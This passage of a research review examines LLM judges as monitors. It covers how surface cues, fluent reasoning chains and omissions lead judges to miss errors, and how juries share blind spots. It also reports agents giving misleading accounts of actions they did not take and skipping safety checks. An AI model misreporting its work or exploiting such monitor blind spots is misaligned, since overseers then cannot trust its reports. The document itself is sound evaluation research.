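| Qwen2.5 32B / QwQ 32B | 66 of 80 | 54 of 80 | 67.7% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, two versions | 65 of 80 | 62 of 80 | 59.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B, two versions | 64 of 80 | 60 of 80 | 64.6% | 77.6% |

Every reasoning model did better on LLMBar but worse on BiasBench, where the losses involved cues such as length and concrete detail. Huang and colleagues explain that reasoning judges often score answers against a list of criteria, and a long, detailed answer can do well on many of them without being right. An answer that ignores the instruction fails the most important criterion, and a judge working through a list notices this more easily.

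The studies used different cues and models. Half of Jayarao and colleagues' cues were statements about an answer, such as who wrote it or how many people liked it, and a judge that works through the answers has little reason to use them. Both studies included length, but Jayarao and colleagues lengthened wrong answers to checkable questions, many of them in maths and coding. A judge can find the errors in these by reasoning, however long the answers are.

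The sharp drops on BiasBench came from R1 and QwQ, two early reasoning models. The Qwen3 versions lost three and four items, which could easily be chance. Jayarao and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models, so the results conflict much less when the models are similar.

The measures also differ. Jayarao and colleagues counted verdicts that stayed the same, whether right or wrong. Huang and colleagues counted correct verdicts on pairs that already contained the cue, with no clean version for comparison, so a model could lose points just for not knowing something. Zhou and colleagues make this objection to BiasBench, arguing that it labels some gaps in knowledge as biases.

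JudgeBiasBench, which has a clean version of every pair, partly supports Huang and colleagues on length. The length cue overturned 22.5% of R1's correct verdicts and 30.5% of o4-mini's, compared with 13% of Kimi K2's. Reasoning therefore seems to protect a judge when the judge can check the answer, but it doesn't reliably protect against length when the judge has to weigh several qualities.

### What happens when the judge reads the answer's reasoning?

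Showing a judge the reasoning that a model wrote before its answer should help, because the judge has more to check. The reasoning can also act as a surface cue, since a wrong answer looks more trustworthy after a page of fluent reasoning than it does as a bare name or number.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judges assess the same answers with and without the reasoning behind them. The judges had to reply without reasoning first. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted, calculated from the published rates, for questions from Natural Questions, most of which ask for a single fact.

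| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers: answer only | Qwen3-8B's answers: with reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers: answer only | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

With Qwen3-8B's answers, the weak judge accepted far more errors once it could read the reasoning, while DeepSeek and Claude accepted fewer. One answer named the wrong woman as the girl in a Green Day music video. Its reasoning began by placing the song on the wrong album and was consistent from there. A judge that can recognize the album error has reason to doubt what follows, whereas a weak judge detects only the consistency.

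The strong judges improved partly by becoming stricter. After reading Qwen3-8B's reasoning, Claude rejected 44% of the correct answers, up from 9%. Its agreement with the true labels rose from 76% to 84%, but only because about three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.74, while DeepSeek's rose slightly, from 0.73 to 0.76. The judges had to label each answer "certain" or "uncertain", so Claude may have been reacting to words such as "maybe" in the reasoning.

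The results are much worse for DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, where every judge accepted several times as many errors after reading the model's reasoning. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.55 and Claude's from 0.90 to 0.57, close to guessing. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning is plausible and well organised even when its conclusion is wrong. This fits the earlier finding that strong solvers make mistakes that are harder to catch.

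Reading the reasoning was more useful in maths, where it reduced false alarms. When GPT-4o saw only DeepSeek's final answers to school-level problems, it rejected about a third of the correct ones, presumably because it had to reply without solving the problems itself. When it also saw the reasoning, it rejected 2% of the correct answers, but it accepted 16 of the 22 wrong ones, up from 5.

Tu and colleagues also tested what the judges were responding to by inserting four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about the Earth's orbit, before Qwen3-8B's reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%, and DeepSeek's fell from 24% to 1%, although 45% of the answers were correct. The same sentences had less effect when placed after the reasoning. Making one of the four sentences false lowered GPT-4o's rate further, to 13%, but making all of them false raised it to 23%. The strong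 judges noticed that something was wrong with the text, but rejected correct answers because of it. They seem to rely on how coherent the reasoning looks, which works only when incoherence and error occur together.

This experiment doesn't rule out that a judge might do better if it reasoned before its verdict. But newer models are not generally immune to surface cues. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 judges on tasks that include images. Plausible explanations made all of them more likely to accept an answer, except Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna.

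### Can instructions make a judge ignore the cue?

Huang and colleagues got large improvements by having the judge first write an evaluation plan that separated the main criteria from the secondary ones. The best version combined this plan with one the researchers wrote for each type of task. It raised R1's score on BiasBench from 65% to 97.5% and slightly improved its accuracy on RewardBench. A plan doesn't give the judge any new facts, so R1 must already have been able to recognise most of the better answers and was giving too much weight to something else. Plans written by the judges alone were less reliable. They helped R1, made no difference to DeepSeek-V3 and lowered Qwen2.5 32B's score from 82.5% to 75%.

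Wang and colleagues got mixed results from warning judges about specific biases. When judges were shown a claim about what the majority believed, telling them to resist popular opinion and check experts' claims raised average accuracy from 47% to 66% on one preference dataset but lowered it from 50% to 48% on chemistry questions. A general instruction to look for bias in their own reasoning raised the chemistry average to 58%.

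A warning can also make a judge too suspicious. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, judges missed outdated documents when an accompanying record showed no problem. When told that the record might be incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 again caught most or all of the outdated documents it had led them to miss, but their false alarms also returned.

Judges with tools can still be swayed by surface cues. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studies judges that can run their own checks on an agent's work, and classifies the cases in which a cue turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In some, the judge skipped a decisive check that it had made without the cue. In others, it claimed something that its own observations didn't support, or applied a real criterion more strictly than it had without the cue.

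A developer is unlikely to discover these biases by reading the judge's explanations. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) gave judges false information about an answer, such as its source or age, and found that they often changed their verdicts without mentioning that information.

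## Which errors do judges miss however capable they are?

However capable a judge is, it can't detect an error that makes no difference to the material it reads. Judges also overlook omissions, pass outputs despite noticing a problem, and believe false statements too readily, though better models may partly overcome these failures. Omissions seem the hardest to catch, and so far breaking the task into small checks has helped with them more than giving the judge longer to reason.

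### When the faulty and clean versions look the same

Suppose an agent skips a safety check but writes the same final reply that it would have written anyway. A judge that reads only the reply receives identical text for the faulty run and for its clean original. Call that text *v*. The verdict depends only on what the judge reads, so the expected value of Δ is

$$P(\text{flag} \mid v) - P(\text{flag} \mid v) = 0$$

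This holds even if the verdict is partly random, because the same text always has the same chance of being flagged. A larger model or a longer chain of reasoning may change that chance, but it changes both terms equally.

In the clinical tests in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, when the six judges saw only the task and the agent's final answer, their average Δ was −0.01 on faults that left the answer unchanged. They flagged 56% of the clean records, so they must have flagged about the same share of the faulty ones. Size made no difference, as every judge from 8B to 120B had a Δ between −0.04 and 0.04 over all the faults.

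The argument applies to ordinary programs too. The benchmark's own grader, a program that checks the agent's answers and orders, accepted all 38 runs from which Ghafouri had deleted a required laboratory look-up.

More surprisingly, the judges did no better on faults that did change the final answer, where Δ was 0.01. The argument above doesn't apply here, because the two versions differ. But many magnesium levels are plausible, so a judge without the patient's record can't tell whether the reported one is right. It can use only its general knowledge, though a more capable judge might have more of it.

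### Can a better judge make up for a missing source?

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges of 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a dataset in which people have marked whether a source document supports each claim. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Flash.

The judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The document therefore added about 0.2, while judges without it differed by at most 0.022. On a second dataset, where the judges had to find the faulty passages in longer answers, Opus without the source document did worse than a cheaper judge with it.

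One case from that dataset shows why. A user asked about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The system found three passages and replied that they didn't contain the answer. The reply looked cautious, and a judge that read only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge also received the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range per square foot.

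Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho describe the flat scores without the source as a plateau over a narrow range of judges, not a proven limit. Their theory deserves more doubt than their comparison. Before the experiments, they wrote down 83 testable predictions, many drawn from cybernetics, the study of control systems. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the thresholds set in advance, and most of the numerical predictions from the theory failed. But they measured the benefit of the source document directly and found it in all eleven parts of LLM-AggreFact.

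The plateau probably also depends on the kind of claim. In the medical tests by Farrow and colleagues, a stronger judge did much better than a weaker one when neither had a source, because the facts were general medical knowledge that a model could have learned. More training would not give a model facts such as the results of a particular patient's recent blood test.

Supplying a source doesn't always help much either. Kumar and colleagues found that it raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 with dialogues, and from 0.689 to 0.700 with summaries of long documents. They suspect that the judge couldn't use so much text. A more capable judge might do better, since it has been given the evidence. Selecting the relevant text may also help. In another test, the judge saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source. It still found 98% of the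 errors it had found with the full source, though false alarms rose slightly.

A judge that lacks the evidence it needs can do harm if a system acts on its objections. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge responses alongside the users' requests, but hid from it the requirements on format, length and keywords. Two small open-weight models then revised their responses to meet its objections, and the share of requirements the responses met fell by 8 percentage points. When the same models were told to revise but given no objections, the share rose by about 6 points.

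### When something is missing rather than wrong

Judges often fail to notice that a fact is missing from an output, even when they have a source to compare it against. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this on notes of medical consultations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, which draft such notes from a recording of the conversation. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in these drafts.

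The researchers started with notes that recorded the important facts from consultation transcripts. In some copies they removed one fact, such as a drug allergy, and in others they added or altered a statement. The main test set has 293 copies with omissions, 202 with added or altered content and 112 originals. The judge read one note at a time, along with its transcript.

Fox and colleagues set up one GPT-family model as a judge in eight ways. They varied whether it had to look for missing facts or only for unsupported statements, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it judged once or eight times. None of the eight versions could reason at length, because the researchers wanted to match the budgets of judges in everyday use. The first three rows of the table show three of these versions, and the last two show methods designed to find omissions, which are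 described below.

| Judge | Paired AUROC: omissions | Paired AUROC: added or altered content | Omissions detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for unsupported statements only, yes or no | 0.50 | 0.88 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Also looks for missing facts, yes or no | 0.54 | 0.79 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Also looks for missing facts, eight scores combined | 0.63 | 0.94 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Fact-by-fact pipeline | 0.80 | 0.66 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
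| Prompt that lists facts first, with reasoning | 0.67 | 0.98 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The first judge had no instruction to look for missing facts, so its score of 0.50 is unsurprising. The next two had that instruction but still did badly. The yes-or-no version detected 40% of the omissions but also flagged nearly a third of the clean notes.

Fox and colleagues explain that an omission leaves nothing to point at. A judge can look for false statements by comparing each sentence in the note with the transcript, but to notice a missing fact it has to think of the fact first. The same difficulty would explain why judges rated maths solutions as fairly complete after Mittal and Arike had deleted most of the middle steps. It doesn't seem to affect people in the same way. In a separate study of AI-drafted messages to patients, physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted omissions,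 about the same share as for other errors.

### Does more reasoning help with omissions?

Reasoning helped, but less than changing the task did. Fox and colleagues ran the same prompts on a smaller set of 131 omissions, with no reasoning and with a high reasoning setting, and measured performance by paired AUROC.

| Prompt | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Check for unsupported statements and missing facts | 0.570 | 0.670 |
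| The same, with a list of facts from the transcript | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Hand-written omission prompt with eight examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| Prompt that lists facts first | 0.546 | 0.669 |

A model that checked each fact separately reached 0.786 on these pairs with no reasoning at all.

Fox and colleagues conclude that reasoning widens the gap between how well judges detect omissions and how well they detect other errors, because judges also got better at detecting added and altered content. That conclusion is based on only 20 pairs with such content. One prompt has published figures for the full test set both with and without reasoning, and the gap for that prompt stayed at 0.31. So reasoning seems to improve detection of both kinds of error without narrowing the gap.

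The choice of model also matters. With an ordinary prompt, a Gemini judge detected about 20% of the omissions and flagged less than 4% of the clean notes. No version of the GPT judge matched this with an ordinary prompt. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Gemini model's reasoning can't be switched off, but it suggests that "near chance" describes one model run cheaply rather than a fixed limit. Gemini was still worse at detecting omissions, with a paired AUROC of 0.55 or 0.68, depending on the prompt, compared with above 0.95 on added or altered content.

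### Turning a missing fact into something to check

Both of the better methods turn the open question "is anything missing?" into a series of specific ones. The pipeline works in four steps:

1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second pass removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by how much they matter.
3. The judge checks whether each fact is in the note.
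4. The pipeline flags the note if any fact graded as critical is absent.

The other method puts much the same procedure into one prompt, produced by an optimiser, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the better versions. The prompt did badly until Fox and colleagues let the model reason at length, because it couldn't list dozens of facts and check them all in a short answer. The method then detected more omissions than the pipeline at about a tenth of the cost per note, but it gives only a score, while the pipeline identifies the missing fact.

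Giving the judge the list of facts accounted for only about a third of the improvement, raising its paired AUROC from 0.570 to 0.634 when it still gave one overall score. The rest came from requiring a separate verdict on every fact.

The pipeline may have an advantage on this test because the researchers also built the test by first listing facts from the transcript. However, a simpler fact-checking method with its own prompts and its own list of facts scored about as well on the same pairs. A physician who was one of the paper's authors also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed. The physician didn't know which verdict came from which judge, and agreed with the pipeline every time.

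The better method still misses 63% of the omissions. Of the 57 omissions where the missing fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, the pipeline caught none and the single prompt caught four. These omissions can matter, though some readers wouldn't call such a note faulty. The remaining mention is nearly always under a different heading, so a doctor who looks for an allergy in the allergy section may not find it. The pipeline is also worse than an ordinary judge at catching false additions, because an invented statement doesn't remove any of the facts on its list. A developer would need to run a second judge alongside it to catch them.

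Omissions are even harder to detect in real notes. *One note in three* (2026), a companion study, examined 565 notes from three commercial scribes, and Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 of them. The single prompt flagged 85% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 44% of the notes in which reviewers had confirmed no error. Some of those 44% may be correct flags, since the reviewers could have missed something. With a stricter threshold, the prompt flagged 32% of the first group and 5% of the second, so a developer can't simply reuse a threshold that worked on planted omissions.

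### When the judge notices an error but doesn't penalise it

Doddapaneni and colleagues checked how often judges in the FBI study mentioned an error without lowering the score. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the explanations behind unchanged scores and asked whether each one reported a mistake. Counting the reported mistakes as detections improved the results only slightly. GPT-3.5-Turbo did not classify the explanations very reliably, but it seems that judges usually hadn't mentioned the errors they failed to penalise. Widening the scale from three points to five also brought only a small improvement, so lack of room on the scale wasn't the main reason scores stayed the same.

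Ghafouri found the same behaviour in newer judges. She reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts on records with misreported values, the fault her judges missed most often. In nine of them, the judge's explanation acknowledged the contradiction. If those 40 are typical, flagging every contradiction the judges noticed would have raised the detection rate for these faults from 49% to about 60%. Because the sample is small, the true share of such verdicts that acknowledge the contradiction could be anywhere from about one in eight to three in eight.

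Judges may miss some errors partly because of the question they are asked. If an agent orders the right drug but reports the wrong laboratory value, a judge may still decide that the task as a whole went well. Mohammadi tested this on his simulated support desk by showing a judge every step of each run and varying the question. On faults that left the reply unchanged, Δ was 0.69 when he asked only about the reply and 1.00 when he told the judge to check each step. When asked only about the reply, the judge was arguably correct to pass some of the runs whose faults it missed.

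An error can also go undetected when a program combines several verdicts into one score. The pipeline that Fox and colleagues built averages its verdicts on about 38 facts, so one missing fact hardly changes the score. Clean notes contained 95.3% of their listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. When the pipeline flagged notes that scored below a threshold, it detected 7.6% of the omissions and falsely flagged 2.1% of clean notes. Using the same verdicts to flag any note that lacked a critical fact detected 20.6% of the omissions at the same false-alarm rate.

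Developers can therefore catch some of these errors without a better model, but acting on every objection would cause false alarms. When Fox and colleagues extended the rule to less important facts, it caught 59% of the omissions but also flagged 36% of the clean notes. Deciding which objections matter still takes judgement, and a more capable model may be better at that.

### When the judge believes what it reads

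Judges miss some errors because they tend to accept statements as true, which researchers call truth bias. Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, collected 4,800 verdicts from eight models on whether statements were true. Reasoning models had less truth bias than non-reasoning ones, but more than people had shown in earlier research. The models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

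Truth bias comes from a judge's threshold for calling a statement false, and it can hide the judge's ability to tell true from false. A hypothetical judge that accepts 90% of true statements and 60% of false ones detects only 40% of the false statements and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. By the signal-detection formulas given earlier, the same judge with a neutral threshold would detect about 70% of the false statements and wrongly flag about 30% of the true ones.

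Judges of agents are especially exposed to this problem because an agent's record contains its own account of what it did. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which tests judges on records of agents using websites, a GPT-4o judge accepted an agent's misleading account, wrote that the agent had successfully applied a filter, and wrongly passed the run. In another case, it concluded that the agent had bought a box of cereal when it hadn't. Ghafouri's judges were given the list of actions, yet they missed a fifth of the cases in which the agent claimed to have placed an order that wasn't on the list.

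Some judges are too suspicious, though. Her judges flagged more than half of the clean records when they saw only the final answer. Kumar and colleagues gave their judges instructions that listed the kinds of error to look for. Without the source, those judges marked 73% to 80% of the text in error-free answers as wrong, compared with 25% to 57% when they had it. A judge that seems too trusting with one prompt may therefore be too suspicious with another, and the evidence it is given affects this as much as the model does.

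## Does combining several judges catch what one misses?

A group of judges usually catches more errors than a typical member alone, but it often does little better than its best member. Judges tend to miss the same errors, and voting can't catch an error they all miss. A group can also seem better at catching errors just because it objects more often.

### Four ways to combine judges

A majority vote flags an output if more than half of the judges do. It removes mistakes that only one judge makes, both misses and false alarms. But it helps with an error only if each judge is more likely than not to catch it. If three judges each have an independent 40% chance of catching an error, a majority will catch it only 35% of the time.

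Another rule flags an output if any judge does. Its detection rate is at least as high as the best single judge's, but its false-alarm rate is at least as high as the worst single judge's.

Averaging scores evens out random variation and takes account of how serious each judge thinks a fault is, but it can also hide a single judge's objection. If two judges give an answer 9 out of 10 and a third notices a wrong date and gives it 3, the average is 7. Whether the answer is flagged depends on the cut-off score, as do the detection and false-alarm rates.

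Judges can also discuss an output before they reach a verdict. One judge may point out an error that the others overlooked, or show that an objection is mistaken. It may also persuade the others to drop a correct objection, so the effect on either rate is hard to predict.

### How much do shared misses matter?

Combining judges helps less when they miss the same errors. In an invented example, three judges each miss 20% of errors and raise false alarms on 10% of clean outputs. The table compares judges whose mistakes are independent with judges who share half of their mistakes.

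| Rule | Missed: independent | Missed: half shared | False alarms: independent | False alarms: half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 10.4% | 13.1% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Any of three | 0.8% | 10.1% | 27.1% | 19.2% |

In general, let *q* be the share of errors each judge misses, and *s* the proportion of those misses that all the judges share. On the remaining errors, each judge misses with probability *r*, and a majority of three misses

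$$sq + (1 - sq)(3r^2 - 2r^3), \qquad r = \frac{(1-s)\,q}{1 - sq}$$

The first term is the share of errors that every judge misses. With half of the misses shared, it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. Adding more judges of the same kind can shrink the second term towards zero but can't reduce the first, so together they would still miss at least 10% of errors.

Shared mistakes hurt the any-judge rule most, because its main advantage is that it misses very few errors when judges are independent. When half of the mistakes are shared, its Δ is 0.71, barely above the single judge's 0.70, while the majority vote still reaches 0.81.

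### Could three judges catch 98% of planted errors?

Mittal and Arike suggest that combining their three judges could raise detection of faulty steps in maths solutions above 98%. They didn't test a combined judge, but their published counts allow a check. When the judges saw each solution only up to the changed step, all three caught the same 359 of the 450 planted errors. GPT-4.1 missed 78, o4-mini missed 36 and DeepSeek-V3.1 missed 24. Together with the counts of errors that only one judge missed, these figures imply that all three missed between five and nine errors.

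Flagging every step that at least one judge flagged would therefore have caught 98% to 99% of the errors, in line with the estimate. But DeepSeek alone flagged 29.6% of the correct steps, so the combined judge would have flagged at least as many. Its Δ could have been no higher than 0.69, well below o4-mini's 0.82 alone.

A majority vote would have caught about 91% of the errors, fewer than DeepSeek's 94.7%. Its false-alarm rate would have been far lower than the any-judge rule's, at about 7% if the judges' false alarms were independent. That would give a Δ of about 0.84, slightly better than o4-mini's. This advantage could easily disappear if the judges tended at all to object to the same correct steps.

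At least one other judge also missed 32 of the 36 errors that o4-mini missed, although Mittal and Arike describe the judges' failures as complementary. If the misses had been independent, the expected number of errors missed by all three judges would have been less than one out of 450.

### Amazon's Reasoning Jury

The best results for combined judges come from *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon paper in which several models look for faulty steps in long solutions. Working alone, each model first reads the problem and the solution, then lists the faults it finds with step numbers, an explanation, quoted evidence and a severity rating. The jury then combines these lists in one of two ways.

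In consolidation, one model reads the solution and all the lists of faults, checks each fault, merges duplicates and adds any the others missed. In deliberation, a moderator runs a discussion in which every juror must speak at least once per round. The moderator can't see the problem or the solution, which is meant to stop it from acting as an extra juror. The jury keeps a fault if a majority endorses it or if nobody contests it.

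Wang and colleagues tested the juries mainly on the 200 olympiad-level solutions in *Hard2Verify*. They scored every step, and a step that builds on an earlier error counts as faulty too. Balanced F1 here combines the share of faulty steps flagged with the share of sound steps not flagged. The table compares different ways of combining the same initial lists. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published results.

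| Judges | Rule | Faulty steps flagged | Sound steps flagged | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B, run three times | Best single run | 55% | 7% | 69.3 |
| gpt-oss 120B, run three times | Majority | 52% | 6% | 67.4 |
| gpt-oss 120B, run three times | Any | 74% | 13% | 80.2 |
| gpt-oss 120B, run three times | Deliberation | 79% | 14% | 82.3 |
| Five small or medium open-weight models | Best single judge | 50% | 7% | 65.4 |
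| Five small or medium open-weight models | Majority | 38% | 2% | 54.9 |
| Five small or medium open-weight models | Any | 79% | 20% | 79.4 |
| Five small or medium open-weight models | Deliberation | 77% | 15% | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.4 and four other strong models | GPT-5.4 alone | 83% | 15% | 83.9 |
| GPT-5.4 and four other strong models | Majority | 63% | 7% | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.4 and four other strong models | Any | 88% | 24% | 81.5 |
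| GPT-5.4 and four other strong models | Deliberation | 87% | 18% | 84.4 |

Majority voting did worst in all three groups because the judges often flagged different steps. With the five small or medium models, for example, about 40% of the faulty steps were flagged by only one or two judges, too few for a majority.

The gpt-oss jury clearly beat Claude Opus 4.6 (73.7), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (71.2) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (69.5), but it didn't beat GPT-5.4. Adding four strong models to GPT-5.4 raised the score by half a point, well within the margin of error of about 2.5 points. Without GPT-5.4, the other four reached 81.7, eight points above the best single model among them.

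The claim that a jury costs 8% to 16% as much as a frontier judge is based only on a comparison with Opus 4.6. Judging the 200 solutions cost $79.13 with Opus, $12.35 with the gpt-oss jury using deliberation, and $6.50 with the jury using consolidation. The consolidation version scored 80.3. The jury was cheaper because gpt-oss has a low price per token. With deliberation, it used 7.6 times as many tokens as Opus and made nearly 11 times as many calls, so it is slower.

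### Did diversity, discussion or extra computation produce the gain?

A jury didn't need a mix of models to do well. Three runs of gpt-oss scored slightly higher than either jury of five different open-weight models. Deliberation also helped three runs of the weaker Qwen3.6 27B, which scored 72.5 together, up from 60.7 for the best single run. That is still nearly ten points below the gpt-oss jury, so the quality of the jurors mattered more than their variety.

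Discussion added little beyond pooling the lists. It scored higher than the any-judge rule in four of the six juries and lower in the other two. With the three gpt-oss runs, pooling alone accounted for 11 of the 13 points gained. But discussion does merge overlapping complaints into one list, which is useful to a developer even if the score hardly changes.

Discussion between judges did less well in an older test. A 2024 judge in which several agents debate the answers scored 34% on JudgeBench, while GPT-4o alone scored 57% with the better prompt. The debating judge may have scored low partly because some of its verdicts changed when the order of the answers was reversed.

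Extra computation is harder to rule out because Wang and colleagues didn't compare the jury with a single judge given the same number of tokens, for example by asking it to keep looking for more faults. But running one model several times doesn't always help much. In the RewardBench tests by Jayarao and colleagues, combining several verdicts raised a small judge's score by only about one point. A judge choosing between two answers may pick the same one each time, whereas separate searches through a long solution can turn up different faults.

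Much of the jury's 13-point gain may come from flagging more steps. By the signal-detection formulas given earlier, the jury was better at separating faulty steps from sound ones, with a sensitivity *d′* of about 1.9, compared with about 1.6 for the best single gpt-oss run. But the single run also had a high threshold for flagging steps. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, it would have scored about 79 on balanced F1 instead of 69, which would account for most of the gain.

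The instructions probably contributed to this reluctance, because they limited each juror to highly specific objections. With the original *Hard2Verify* instructions, which require a verdict on every step, gpt-oss 120B scored 74.6 alone at its high reasoning setting. GPT-5.4 also did slightly better with those instructions. Its score of 85.3 was higher than the 84.4 of the five-model jury that included it, but the difference is within the margin of error.

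The threshold effect is even clearer on DeltaBench, a larger set of long reasoning records with labelled faulty sections. On 1,226 of these records, the gpt-oss jury scored 61.5, compared with 55.7 for its best member, 58.4 for Opus 4.6 and 61.8 for GPT-5.4. The jury flagged 64% of the faulty sections, while its best member flagged 44%, but it also flagged more of the sound ones (40%, compared with 23%). Its Δ was only slightly higher than its best member's, at about 0.23 compared with 0.21.

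Wang and colleagues also tested whether a jury's findings help correct mistakes. Four open-weight models reviewed 1,920 solutions to competition problems and flagged 97% of those with wrong answers and 33% of those with right answers. Some of the flagged solutions with right answers may have contained real faults that didn't affect the answer. The model that had written the flagged solutions then tried those problems again. It got 76.2% right when given the jury's explanations and severity ratings, and 71.2% when given only the step numbers. The study didn't compare the jury with a single judge.

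### Do different kinds of judge make different mistakes?

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether a judge built in a different way is more likely to catch what other judges miss. They compared Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted verdict but writes no reasoning, with GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 5,003 judgments of essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had rated.

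The researchers collected 84 of Jev's most confident errors, 12 from each of seven sets of ratings. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these cases, and 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. The expected share was about 50%, based on how often each model gave the same wrong answer in other cases with the same criterion and human rating. This baseline is needed because overly strict judges will often agree by accident.

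More expensive models from the same companies repeated 95% of Jev's confident errors, and the cheaper models repeated 97% when they used more reasoning. Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's type, had more errors of its own, but the three language models still repeated 87% of its most confident errors.

Combining the judges therefore improved accuracy little. The median verdict of Rao and Callison-Burch's jury was never significantly more accurate than the best individual judge. They also tried a cascade, in which a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a language model. The cascade often cut costs by more than half, but it beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when they chose the confidence threshold using the right answers.

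These results concern agreement with human ratings, not planted errors. Of 72 confident Jev errors on texts with several raters, 62 were on texts where the raters disagreed with each other. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable verdicts, or the result of rating conventions the judges weren't told about. The sample also contains only the errors Jev was most sure of, which other judges are probably more likely to repeat than its uncertain ones. Across all of Jev's errors, repetition exceeded the baseline by 19 to 34 points in six of the seven sets and by 9 points in the other.

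### Do more capable models share more mistakes?

Evidence from 2025 suggests that different models often make the same mistakes, at least on multiple-choice questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance, and 42% of the time on the second, compared with 13% by chance.

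More accurate models agreed on more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement, while coming from the same company added 2.2 points. On the second, a shared company or architecture mattered more (about 7 points each), and accuracy mattered less. Choosing judges from different companies therefore reduces shared mistakes, but not reliably.

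Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They compared how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they were independent:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the observed agreement and *c*<sub>exp</sub> is the agreement expected from the models' accuracies. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option. In a simpler case, two independent models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree on about 65% of them, because they would often both be right and occasionally choose the same wrong option. If two models with the same accuracy agreed on 80%, their score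 would be (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.4.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. Harder questions made only a slight difference, so the trend doesn't seem to come only from strong models failing mainly on hard questions. But wrong answer keys could contribute, because accurate models that all choose the right answer would then appear to share a mistake.

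These studies measure mistakes in solving problems, but a judge also tends to accept an answer containing a mistake that the judge itself makes. Kim and colleagues found that, for this reason, judges that used their own answers as the answer key overrated models less accurate than themselves. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models. Every judge gave higher marks to models similar to itself, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate.

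Goel and colleagues warn that this trend could undermine juries, but judges that share a larger proportion of their mistakes don't necessarily let more errors through as a group. Suppose older judges each miss 20% of errors and share a quarter of those misses, while newer judges each miss 8% and share half. All the older judges then miss the same 5% of errors, and all the newer ones miss the same 4%. The newer group lets fewer errors through, but combining its judges can lower the miss rate by at most 4 percentage points, compared with 15 for the older group.

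Most of the models in the two 2025 studies are now old, and neither study measures how often judges miss the same planted errors as the judges improve. Rao and Callison-Burch's newer results show heavy overlap among models from 2026 but little difference between cheaper and more expensive ones.

### Six clinical judges and a rule-based checker

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* tested six judges on planted clinical errors, both individually and combined. The average Δ for a single judge was 0.75, and the best judge had 0.81. Combining all six gave about 0.85. A group therefore helps a developer who doesn't know which judge is best more than one who has already tested them.

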